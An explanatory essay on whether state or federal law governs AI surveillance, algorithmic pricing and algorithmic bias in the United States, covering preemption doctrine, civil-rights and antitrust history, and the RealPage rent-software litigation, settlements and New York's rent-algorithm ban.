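# State or federal law for AI surveillance, algorithmic pricing and algorithmic bias in the United States

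## How states and Washington came to share consumer protection and civil rights

Congress makes law for the whole country on the subjects the Constitution lists, including commerce between the states. The states make law on nearly everything else, and on much of what Congress covers. Software that sets prices, recognises faces, flies drones or sorts job applicants is subject to both federal and state law, and for several years states, cities, federal agencies, companies and courts have disagreed about which level of government should regulate it.

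Landlords in many cities have set rents with software from RealPage, a Texas company, that drew on data from competing landlords. Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, used face-recognition cameras that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and in December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, moved to bar it from using the technology for five years. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent camera drones to emergency calls since 2018, and the drones fly over back gardens on the way. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle a federal complaint that its application software rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

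Price-fixing, false accusation, snooping and discrimination have long legal histories, and the states have played a large part in most of them. State officials who want to keep their authority over software that can cause these harms rely on that record. How well it supports their case depends partly on constitutional doctrine and partly on how the states used their authority before they shared it with the federal government.

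### Police power, preemption, floors and ceilings

A state may legislate for the health, safety and welfare of its people without a specific grant of authority. Lawyers call this the police power. Congress has no such power, so each federal statute must rest on a power listed in the Constitution, usually the power to regulate interstate commerce or the power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. The commerce power is broad enough to cover most commercial uses of AI, so the difference seldom prevents Congress from acting. But it explains why the states already have so many broad, general-purpose statutes in force when a new technology arrives.

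The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law override contrary state law, an effect called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides preemption into express and implied forms. It is express when Congress writes it into the statute and implied when courts infer it, which they do on two grounds. Courts find field preemption when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state law. The Supreme Court has found it in areas such as alien registration and nuclear safety. Courts find conflict preemption when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Even when a statute has an express clause, courts may still find implied preemption and displace more state law than the clause names.

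The hard cases arise when both governments pursue the same end and the state goes further. Michael Herz, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) in which federal law requires a 50 percent cut in emissions and New York requires 75 percent. A factory can satisfy both laws by cutting 75 percent, but federal officials may have weighed the costs and chosen 50 deliberately. New York's law stands if Congress meant 50 percent as a minimum, called a federal floor, and falls if Congress meant it as the most any government could demand, called a federal ceiling.

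Small differences in a federal statute's wording can greatly change how much state law it displaces, as the cases that Adkins and colleagues collect show. In 1978 Congress barred state laws "related to" airline prices, routes and services, and the Supreme Court read the phrase broadly enough to displace state guidelines on how airlines advertise their fares. The federal railroad statute is narrower and lets states regulate until a federal rule is "covering" the same subject. After a collision at a grade crossing, the Court therefore rejected a claim that the train had gone too fast, because federal rules set speed limits, but allowed a claim that the crossing lacked adequate warning devices. A third type of clause forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Court held that such a clause displaced California's slaughterhouse rules, even though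 slaughterhouses could comply with both sets of rules. The word "requirements" also matters because it normally covers the duties that juries enforce in lawsuits as well as the rules that legislatures enact.

Savings clauses, by contrast, list the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. Several federal consumer statutes displace only "inconsistent" state laws and add that a law giving consumers more protection is not inconsistent, so states can exceed the federal minimum. Other savings clauses protect state law less reliably. The federal car-safety statute preserves liability under state common law, but in 2000 the Supreme Court held that it could still find an implied conflict with federal law, and it blocked a common-law suit on that ground.

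The federal trucking law at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) contains both kinds of clause. It displaces state laws on truckers' prices, routes and services but preserves states' authority over motor-vehicle safety. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his on an Illinois highway, and he sued a broker for negligently hiring the trucking company, which had a poor federal safety rating. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers*, the Court unanimously allowed the suit to proceed under the safety exception.

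Congress cannot order the states to stop legislating. Under *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 decision on sports betting, a federal law preempts state law only if it gives private parties a right or places a restriction on them. Adkins and colleagues note that the airline clause meets this test, although its wording addresses the states, because it in effect gives airlines a right to operate free of state control. The AI bills now before Congress must meet the same test.

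### The presumption against preemption

When a federal statute doesn't make clear whether it displaces state law, courts consider whether the states have traditionally regulated the field. Rice, a grain dealer, complained to the Illinois Commerce Commission in 1944 that warehouse operators charged excessive rates, gave the federal government better terms than other customers, and mixed good public grain with poor grain of their own. The operators held federal licences and argued that only the Secretary of Agriculture could regulate them. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress had entered a field the states traditionally occupied. Illinois had regulated grain elevators since the 1870s, with the Court's approval in *Munn v. Illinois*. The Court therefore started from the assumption that Congress does not supersede the states' historic police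 powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose", and lawyers have quoted this assumption ever since.

Illinois then lost most of the case. The federal statute of 1916 had deferred to state law, but in 1931 Congress removed that deference and made the Secretary's authority over federal licensees "exclusive". The majority held that this change made Congress's purpose clear and manifest enough. It barred Illinois from regulating nine subjects of Rice's complaint, including rates and discrimination, and left the state three on which Congress had not legislated, such as the approval of a warehouse's contracts with its affiliates. Federal law prevailed even where it was weaker. Illinois could set a fair rate, while the Secretary could only suspend or revoke the licence of a warehouse that charged an exorbitant one. Justice Frankfurter dissented and would have kept every state rule that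 did not actually conflict with the Secretary's licensing.

The reason Congress gave in 1931 was the burden on bankers who lent money against warehouse receipts. A Senate committee reported that a careful banker had to follow the laws of 48 states, which it called "an impossible task". Technology companies now make the same argument when they object to a patchwork of state AI laws.

The presumption came from *Rice*, but it helped states win only in later cases. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine, and staff injected Phenergan, an antinausea drug, directly into her vein. Some of the drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. A jury found the drug's label inadequate because it did not warn specifically against that method of injection. It awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to reflect an earlier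 settlement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label, and the manufacturer argued before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that this approval was a complete defence.

Six justices disagreed. FDA rules allowed a company to strengthen a warning before the agency approved the change, so Wyeth could have obeyed both governments. In 1962 Congress had added a clause that preserved state law unless there was a "direct and positive conflict", and in 1976 it wrote an express preemption clause for medical devices but none for prescription drugs. The FDA had declared in 2006 that suits like Levine's threatened its work. The Court refused to defer to that declaration because Congress had not authorised the agency to displace state law directly, the agency had not invited comment on the point, and it had abandoned its earlier view without a reasoned explanation.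 An agency that wants to displace state AI laws therefore needs a regulation with the force of law, or a statute.

The current strength of the presumption against preemption is uncertain. Adkins and colleagues list seven decisions from 2000 to 2013 in which the Supreme Court found preemption without applying the presumption. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply to express preemption clauses. Several federal appeals courts have followed that suggestion, but the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, still applies the presumption to express clauses in areas that states have historically regulated.

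The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) suggests that preemption now depends on the text of federal law. A former soldier, badly injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan, sued the contractor that had employed the bomber. The lower court held that his claims were preempted because they arose from combat. Justice Thomas, writing for a six-justice majority, held that preemption must come from the Constitution or a valid statute, and that no text barred this suit. *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, pointed out that preemption does not divide the justices along the usual lines. Thomas distrusts it as an intrusion on the states, while Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Alito and Kavanaugh are readier to find it. The post therefore suggested that Monsanto might struggle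 to find five votes in a case the Court was about to hear.

In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Monsanto over the label on its weedkiller Roundup. John Durnell had used Roundup for some twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and a Missouri jury agreed with him that the label should have warned of cancer. The Court ruled for Monsanto because the federal pesticide statute forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency had approved a label with no cancer warning. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion does not mention the presumption against preemption. It notes in a footnote that a state may still ban the pesticide outright, even though it cannot require a different label.

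Writing in The Regulatory Review, Herz warns against reading a larger theory of federalism into the decision, and he is right that the majority offers almost none. He somewhat understates the decision's reach when he says it stops at pesticide labels, since the opinion lists similar clauses in the statutes on medical devices, meat, eggs and other goods. Congress has written no such clause for AI, so a company that wants to escape a state AI law has to find a conflict with an existing federal statute. If Congress writes one, its wording will matter far more than who regulated the field first.

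### Three other limits on the states

The Constitution also limits state laws where Congress has not acted. Its grant of power over interstate commerce implies a restriction on the states, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, that mainly bars protectionism. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that forbids the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. California buys almost all its pork from other states, so most of the cost of changing the pens fell outside California. The Supreme Court ruled against the producers, holding that a state law that treats local and outside sellers alike is not invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate in other states. Six of the nine justices kept an older test that strikes down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its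 local benefits. After *Ross*, an AI law that protects people within the state and treats local and outside companies alike is fairly secure, but a law that regulated deals made wholly in other states would not be.

Intergovernmental immunity prevents states from regulating the federal government's own operations or singling out those who do business with it. The rule dates from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), where Maryland tried to tax the national bank. Under this rule, a state cannot tell federal agents when they may use face recognition. Contractors do not automatically share the government's immunity, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Hencely*. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a state may regulate contractors, including the companies that sell face recognition software to federal agents, on the same terms as any private firm.

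The First Amendment limits what a state or federal government can make a business say. The test for most commercial disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require an advertiser to add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what is on offer, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Courts demand a much stronger justification for requirements that fall outside this test. In 2018 the Court refused to apply the lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post notices about state-funded abortions. Requiring shops to post signs saying that cameras are scanning customers' faces looks similar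 to the requirement in the Ohio case. Requiring companies to publish their own assessment of whether their software is biased would be harder to defend, because such an assessment is rarely uncontroversial.

### From false labels to unfair practices

States protected buyers long before the federal government did, through the common law of fraud and through inspection and labelling laws. Sellers resisted with arguments that are still made today. In *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), a syrup manufacturer objected that a Kansas rule requiring it to list its ingredients and their proportions would expose its formula. The U.S. Supreme Court held that nobody has a constitutional right to sell goods without giving the purchaser fair information about them, and that trade secrecy is subject to the state's police power. Later courts have given trade secrets more protection as property, but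 a software vendor that claims secrecy against a state disclosure law still has to address the decision.

Congress created the FTC in 1914 mainly to police competition between businesses. Section 5 of the FTC Act banned "unfair methods of competition", which protected consumers only indirectly. The weakness of this approach became obvious in 1931, when the Supreme Court set aside an FTC order against the seller of a dubious obesity cure because the Commission had shown that the advertising misled the public, but not that it hurt competitors. In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which allowed the FTC to act when customers were deceived without having to show harm to competitors.

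Even after the amendment, only the FTC could enforce Section 5, because the Act gives injured people no private right of action (the right to sue for themselves). One agency could not pursue every dishonest car dealer in the country, so in the late 1960s the FTC worked with the Council of State Governments, an association of state officials, on a model statute for the states to adopt. Within about fifteen years, every state had an unfair and deceptive practices law, based on either this model or its own. The state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces the law, and in most states consumers can sue as well. Many of these statutes direct judges to take guidance from the FTC's interpretation of Section 5.

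The federal and state systems developed as partners, with the Federal Trade Commission recruiting the states. The FTC Act contains no general clause displacing state consumer law. The state statutes are also broad by design. Under a ban on "deceptive practices," an attorney general can sue a company that misdescribes what its cameras do, even if the legislature did not foresee face recognition. But this breadth also means that a business may not learn what counts as unfair until someone sues it. The states' role became more important in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the Commission could not obtain refunds for consumers in court under the provision it had long used for that purpose. The ruling did not affect attorneys general's ability to obtain refunds under state law.

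Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices and firms to monopolise markets, followed a similar course, except that the states legislated first. Kansas passed an antitrust statute in 1889, a year before Congress passed the Sherman Act, and Senator Sherman presented his bill as a supplement to what the states were already doing. State and federal antitrust laws mostly forbid the same conduct, but they can differ on who may collect damages.

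The Supreme Court addressed that difference in a case about cement prices, *California v. ARC America Corp.* (1989). In *Illinois Brick* (1977), the Court had held that only direct purchasers may recover damages under federal antitrust law. If manufacturers fix the price of bricks, the builder who bought them can sue, but the owner who paid more for the building cannot. The Court wanted to avoid double recovery and long calculations of how much of an overcharge each buyer had passed on. Some states let indirect purchasers sue under state law. When cement makers settled a price-fixing case, four states that had bought cement indirectly asked for a share, and a federal appeals court held that *Illinois Brick* preempted their claims. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It began from the presumption in *Rice*, pointed to the long history of state remedies against monopoly, and held that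 *Illinois Brick* interpreted the federal statute and did not set policy for the states.

Since 1976, federal law has allowed state attorneys general to sue for damages under the federal antitrust statutes on behalf of their residents. An attorney general facing coordinated pricing by software can therefore bring a federal claim, a state claim or both, without waiting for the Justice Department.

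### Civil rights: who went first

Some states also acted against employment discrimination well before Congress did. President Roosevelt set up a wartime committee in 1941 to combat discrimination in defence industries, but it had little power, and Congress let it expire in 1946. Southern senators filibustered to block a permanent successor. In March 1945 New York became the first state to pass a law forbidding private employers to discriminate by race, creed, colour or national origin, with a commission to enforce it. New Jersey followed within weeks. By 1964 about half the states had such laws, but none in the former Confederacy did.

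Southern legislatures went beyond inaction and used the police power to require segregation. In 1915, South Carolina made it a crime for a textile mill to let Black and white workers share a room. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld Louisiana's law segregating railway cars as a reasonable exercise of the police power, the same authority on which states now base their consumer and privacy laws.

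The argument for national uniformity did not reliably help victims of discrimination either. Louisiana's Reconstruction legislature had forbidden racial discrimination on steamboats, but in 1878 the Supreme Court struck that law down in *Hall v. DeCuir* as a burden on interstate commerce, reasoning that a boat on the Mississippi could not change its seating rules at each state line. In 1946 the Court used much the same reasoning to strike down Virginia's segregation of passengers on interstate buses. The federal government also discriminated: from the 1930s its housing agency steered mortgage insurance away from Black neighbourhoods.

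The Civil Rights Act of 1964 ended legal segregation in hotels, restaurants and workplaces. Title VII of the act forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Its drafters used two devices to bind states that would not act while preserving the laws of states that already had.

One is referral to a state agency. A worker who believes that an employer has discriminated files a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that the Act created. If the worker's state has its own law against the practice and an agency to enforce it, as New York does, that agency gets the case first, normally for up to 60 days. If the state has no such law, as in Mississippi, the charge goes straight to the EEOC. Most state agencies now have agreements with the EEOC under which a single filing serves for both and the agencies divide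 the work, so the waiting period is often a formality. Workers in states with such an agency also have 300 days to file with the EEOC, instead of 180.

The other device is a pair of savings clauses. One preserves duties under state law, unless the state law would require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The other disclaims any intention to occupy the field. Together they make Title VII a minimum that states may exceed, and *California Federal Savings & Loan Association v. Guerra* (1987) settled how far. Lillian Garland, a receptionist at a California bank, took pregnancy leave and found her job gone when she returned. California law entitled her to return after up to four months. The bank argued that federal law, as amended in 1978, required employers to treat pregnancy the same as any other temporary disability, so California could not require better treatment. The Supreme Court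 upheld the state law, reasoning that Congress had set a minimum for the treatment of pregnant workers and that employers could avoid treating them better than others by extending the same leave to everyone.

### Intention and effect

Civil-rights law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and the distinction is critical for software. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer rejects an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact can occur without intent, when a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others and lacks an adequate justification.

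The Supreme Court recognised the second kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965 the company's Dan River power station in North Carolina had openly confined Black employees to its labour department, where the best-paid worker earned less than the worst-paid worker in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company dropped this policy and began to require new recruits to the better departments to pass two general aptitude tests, in addition to having a high-school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The company had not shown that either requirement measured ability to do the work, and white employees without diplomas were already doing it well. A unanimous Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever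 the employer's motive, unless business necessity justifies them.

In 1991, Congress wrote the disparate impact rule into Title VII as a three-step test. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

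A hiring program trained on a company's past choices can reproduce the pattern of the Dan River plant even if nobody intended it and nobody can say which input was responsible. Disparate-impact law is therefore the natural legal tool against biased software. But the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the Constitution's equal-protection guarantee prohibits only intentional discrimination, so federal disparate-impact law depends on statutes, which Congress could repeal, and on agencies willing to enforce them. A state that has the rule in its own law keeps it whatever Congress or federal agencies do.

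### What the historic role can prove

The states' long role in a field can decide how a court reads an unclear federal statute, as it did for the cement buyers in *ARC America*, but it cannot override a clear one. The Illinois grain commission, for example, lost on nine of twelve points despite its seventy years of history.

Even as a tiebreaker, the argument depends on how one describes the field. A rent-setting program can be described as a price-fixing scheme, which states have policed since before the Sherman Act, or as software sold nationwide, which sounds like interstate commerce. When a local police officer searches with a drone, the drone is also an aircraft in airspace that Washington controls. *Wyeth* helps the states somewhat, because the U.S. Supreme Court applied the presumption against preemption to drug labels despite a century of federal regulation, on the ground that state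 law had been present too. But no rule of logic determines which description is right, and each side will choose the one that suits it.

The states already have working institutions: attorneys general with investigators, civil-rights agencies with caseloads, and judges who have interpreted words like "deceptive" for half a century. That gives them an advantage over a federal agency that does not yet exist. But their record does not show that these offices can audit a pricing model, which takes skills and money that most of them lack.

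States such as New York acted early and boldly on civil rights, while others used the same autonomy to enforce segregation until federal law stopped them. Anyone who cites the early states as a reason to leave AI discrimination to the states has to explain what would protect people in the others. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 set a federal minimum and let states go further, and the record supports that arrangement much better than exclusive control by either level. A state that now goes further than Washington on biased software, as Colorado has tried to do, is using the freedom the Act left it.

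There is much less historical evidence about the burden of differing state laws. The bankers of 1931 had a genuine grievance, and Congress was entitled to decide that a single rule for grain receipts mattered more than Illinois's power to set fair rates. An employer that screens applicants in thirty states may have an equally good grievance, depending on how much those states' laws differ and how much it costs to comply with the strictest.

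## Rent-setting software: the RealPage cases

The dispute over RealPage has drawn on nearly all of the overlapping state and federal antitrust powers. Since 2022, renters, the Justice Department and more than a dozen attorneys general have sued the company or the landlords who use its software. New York and several cities have also banned the use of such software to set rents, and RealPage has challenged bans in court.

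### From a rival's lease to a recommended rent

RealPage's main pricing programs, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used landlords' private records to recommend rents. The U.S. Department of Justice described how they worked in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explained its settlement with RealPage to the court. RealPage denies breaking the law.

Landlords manage large buildings with software, such as RealPage's own OneSite, that records rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies. The pricing programs drew these records from competing landlords. Little of this information is public. A listing shows the asking rent, but not the rent a tenant agreed to pay or how many leases expire in a given month. RealPage and its clients also called and emailed staff at other buildings to collect more information.

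RealPage trained statistical models on nonpublic lease data. One estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a given building, and two others estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew. When a landlord runs the program, it combines these estimates with the building's vacancies and data on competing buildings, then produces a recommended rent for each floor plan and a price for each unit.

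Rules called guardrails could then override the result. The program calculated a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' data. It would recommend rents above the ceiling but never below the floor. If weak demand pointed to a rent of $1,800 and the floor was $1,900, the program would recommend $1,900. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy.

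A landlord could reject the recommendation, but the software made it easier to accept. Sethi (2025), in an essay for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, writes that an "auto-accept" setting was on by default and that landlords had to justify any override to a RealPage pricing adviser. Sethi puts the acceptance rate at 90 percent, while RealPage has said that landlords accept fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases. The difference matters because a recommendation that most landlords ignore cannot do much to coordinate them.

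### Why shared data can raise rents

Rents can rise even when landlords never speak to each other. Suppose Ash and Birch are the only two apartment buildings in a neighbourhood, each with 100 identical apartments and an advertised rent of $2,000 a month. Before the leasing season, each owner decides whether to offer new tenants an unadvertised discount of $100 a month.

| | Ash's monthly income | Birch's monthly income |
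|---|---|---|
| Neither discounts | $180,000 (90 occupied) | $180,000 (90 occupied) |
| Only Ash discounts | $186,200 (98 occupied) | $164,000 (82 occupied) |
| Both discount | $174,800 (92 occupied) | $174,800 (92 occupied) |

If Birch doesn't discount, Ash earns $6,200 more a month by discounting. If Birch does discount, Ash should too, because otherwise it will be left with $164,000. Birch's owner reasons the same way, so both discount and renters pay $1,900.

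Discounting is tempting only while the other owner doesn't know about it. Renters sign for a year, so by the time Birch's owner finds out why Birch is emptying, Ash is full. If both owners license a program that reads every signed lease, Birch's recommended rent drops the day after Ash signs its first discounted tenant. Ash then earns $5,200 a month less than if it had left its rent alone (the bottom row of the table). Once both owners see this, neither discounts, so renters pay $2,000 and four more apartments stand empty.

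Real markets have more than two landlords, and the effect weakens if most of them don't use the software. In and around Charlotte, Durham and Raleigh, North Carolina's attorney general alleged, landlords used RealPage to price roughly one in three apartments with one or two bedrooms, according to the Charlotte station WSOC-TV. Shared data can also lower rents by showing an owner that the rent is too high for the market.

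### Estimates of the effect on rents

The most careful study is *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim. They identified by hand which property managers had adopted pricing software and matched this to rents and occupancy in the managers' buildings from 2005 to 2019. Adopters responded faster to the market. They charged more and accepted more vacancies in booms, and cut rents to fill apartments in slumps. Good pricing software should produce this pattern with or without collusion.

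To separate efficiency from coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how readily renters switch between buildings. They then tested whether the observed rents better fitted a model in which each landlord maximised its own profit or one in which adopters of the same software maximised their profits jointly. The joint model fitted better, and implied an extra markup of about $25 a month on some 4.2 million apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. The result depends on the model of renters' demand, and landlords chose when to adopt the software, possibly for reasons connected with rents. The better fit also does not prove that there was an agreement.

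In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate of the cost to renters, averaging about $70 a month for apartments priced with such software and totaling $3.8 billion in 2023. The city estimates that Sethi quotes range from $27 a month in Minneapolis to $136 in Denver. The Council applied a similar demand model to newer data and assumed that landlords who used the software set rents jointly. Its figures therefore estimate what coordination would cost renters if it happened, and are not evidence that it did. The Council thought its total was too low because the calculation left out landlords who don't use the software but can charge more when their competitors do.

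### The problem of proving an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts have long read this to require an agreement. A landlord who watches rivals' advertised rents and raises its own in response breaks no law. Courts tolerate this partly because they can hardly order a business to ignore its competitors' prices. Sethi argues that software removes this difficulty because a court can order a company to change its code.

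Pricing software poses no legal difficulty when competitors agree to fix prices and then use it to carry out the agreement. David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty to doing this in 2015. RealPage's clients are harder to hold liable. Each landlord signed a licence with RealPage, so the agreements between the company and its landlords are easy to prove. Lawyers call this pattern a hub with spokes. To prove a price-fixing conspiracy among the landlords, renters must also prove the rim, an understanding between landlords, and each landlord can answer that it simply bought a useful product.

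In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the renters' suit proceed, finding enough indication of an agreement among the landlords because a landlord that gives its confidential leases to a company serving its rivals is acting against its own interest unless it expects them to do the same. But the judge declined to treat the scheme as illegal per se, meaning regardless of its effects, so the renters would have had to prove harm to competition in actual markets. A year later a judge in Seattle applied the per se rule to similar claims against Yardi, a RealPage competitor. The National Law Review's *Price Tags and Personal and Competitor Data* (2025) reports that an Illinois federal court also applied the rule in June 2025, in a suit accusing health insurers of using a shared analytics firm, MultiPlan, to underpay doctors outside their networks.

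*Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025) was the first federal appeals court ruling on algorithmic pricing, and the hotels and their software vendor won. Guests at hotels on the Las Vegas Strip complained that the hotels all used Cendyn's software to set room rates. By the appeal, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another and argued instead that the licences, taken together, restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, disagreed. It reasoned that a hotel licensing pricing software was buying an ordinary business input, and that the licence did not stop any hotel from charging what it liked. The software also did not share one hotel's confidential information with another.

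*Gibson* therefore leaves open whether RealPage's pooling of confidential data was legal. But under its reasoning, a vendor would be fairly safe selling the same program to every competitor in town if it kept each client's data separate and let clients reject the recommendations. Section 1 may not apply even if the competitors' prices still rise together.

### The federal settlement

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in a North Carolina federal court in August 2024, and in January 2025 they added six large landlords. Their complaint partly avoided the need to prove that landlords had agreed with one another. It alleged that the agreements to share confidential data were themselves unlawful because they harmed competition. It also alleged that landlords had agreed with RealPage to align their pricing, and that RealPage had used its store of data to monopolise the market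 for rent-setting software.

In November 2025 the department settled with RealPage on terms that restrict how its software is trained and how it recommends rents. The software may no longer use nonpublic data from competing buildings when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train models only on lease data that is at least twelve months old and comes from leases no longer in force. New models may not distinguish between parts of the country, though existing ones may still distinguish between states. Recommended rents must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can rise above the ceiling, and each landlord sets that percentage. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, and it may not telephone competitors for their figures.

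A monitor chosen by the department and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, and the department may inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four. It allows a few exceptions. For example, if a building has less than two years of leasing history, the software may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area.

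RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing in its settlement with the Justice Department. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the department had been willing to "bless the legality" of the company's product changes (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*). A group that favours stronger enforcement objected, and the department replied that the deal fully resolved the problem (Perlman 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). The judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Private plaintiffs cannot use a settlement of this kind as proof of a violation in their own suits.

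### The states and the renters

The states in the North Carolina case did not join the federal settlement. Nine of them, including California, Tennessee and North Carolina, negotiated their own deal with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units. Greystar agreed to pay them $7 million, according to Courthouse News, while its federal settlement required only changes in conduct. LivCor, a Blackstone company, agreed to pay nine states another $7 million and to stop using other landlords' nonpublic data, and the judge entered the judgment in June 2026 (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

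RealPage then argued that its settlement with the Justice Department left the states with no basis to sue. The states asked the court to reject this argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. On October 2, the Illinois Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) that the judge had refused to dismiss the case.

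The District of Columbia has sued RealPage and a group of landlords in its own courts. It settled with two of the landlords for $1.4 million in June 2026 (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*) and later with two more for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). A jury trial against RealPage and the remaining landlords was set for March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date.

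Most of the money came from private lawsuits. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The class includes anyone who rented directly from a landlord in a building licensed for the software at any time between October 18, 2018 and November 21, 2025, according to the settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The settlements cover seven years of rent, but they total less than a tenth of what White House economists estimated renters lost in 2023 alone, and a little over a quarter of one year's loss by Calder-Wang and Kim's lower estimate.

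The class settlements also reduced what some states can win. A federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia may still seek fines and court orders but can't recover money for residents whose claims the class has already settled, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

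The federal government obtained detailed control over how the software works in every state, with a monitor and access to the code. The states won penalties, which the federal settlements with RealPage and Greystar lacked, and are still suing RealPage. The penalties are small. Greystar's $7 million is less than $9 for each apartment it manages, though many of those apartments are outside the nine states. The states' involvement may matter more than the penalties, because a company can't end the litigation by settling with one federal administration.

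### New statutes and the First Amendment

Several state legislatures have tried to make such cases easier to bring. The main difficulty is writing a rule that doesn't require proof of a conspiracy but still allows ordinary business advice. Federal preemption is a smaller obstacle, because the Supreme Court's *ARC America* decision lets states go further than federal antitrust law.

California amended its antitrust statute in October 2025 with AB 325, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. It applies to every industry and makes no exception for public data. It bans using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and separately bans coercing anyone to adopt the recommended price. The National Law Review notes that it also lowers the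 pleading standard. A plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that each business acted independently, so more cases should survive long enough for the plaintiff to obtain internal documents. At trial, the plaintiff must still prove either an agreement or coercion.

New York went further, but only for housing. A law that took effect in December 2025 bans landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". This broadly means collecting rents or lease terms from several owners, analysing them and recommending a price. Renters do not have to prove that the landlords agreed with one another, and the ban applies even when the data are public.

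RealPage sued before the law took effect. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support* (2025) argues that the law, which RealPage calls the "Rent Advice Statute", restricts speech. On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision. According to Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (2026), she held that a recommended rent is commercial speech even though software generates it. The state must therefore show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose. She thought the state would probably fail to do so, but called the decision a "close call". New York has asked her to reconsider. The latest reported step is RealPage's opposition to that request, covered in Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

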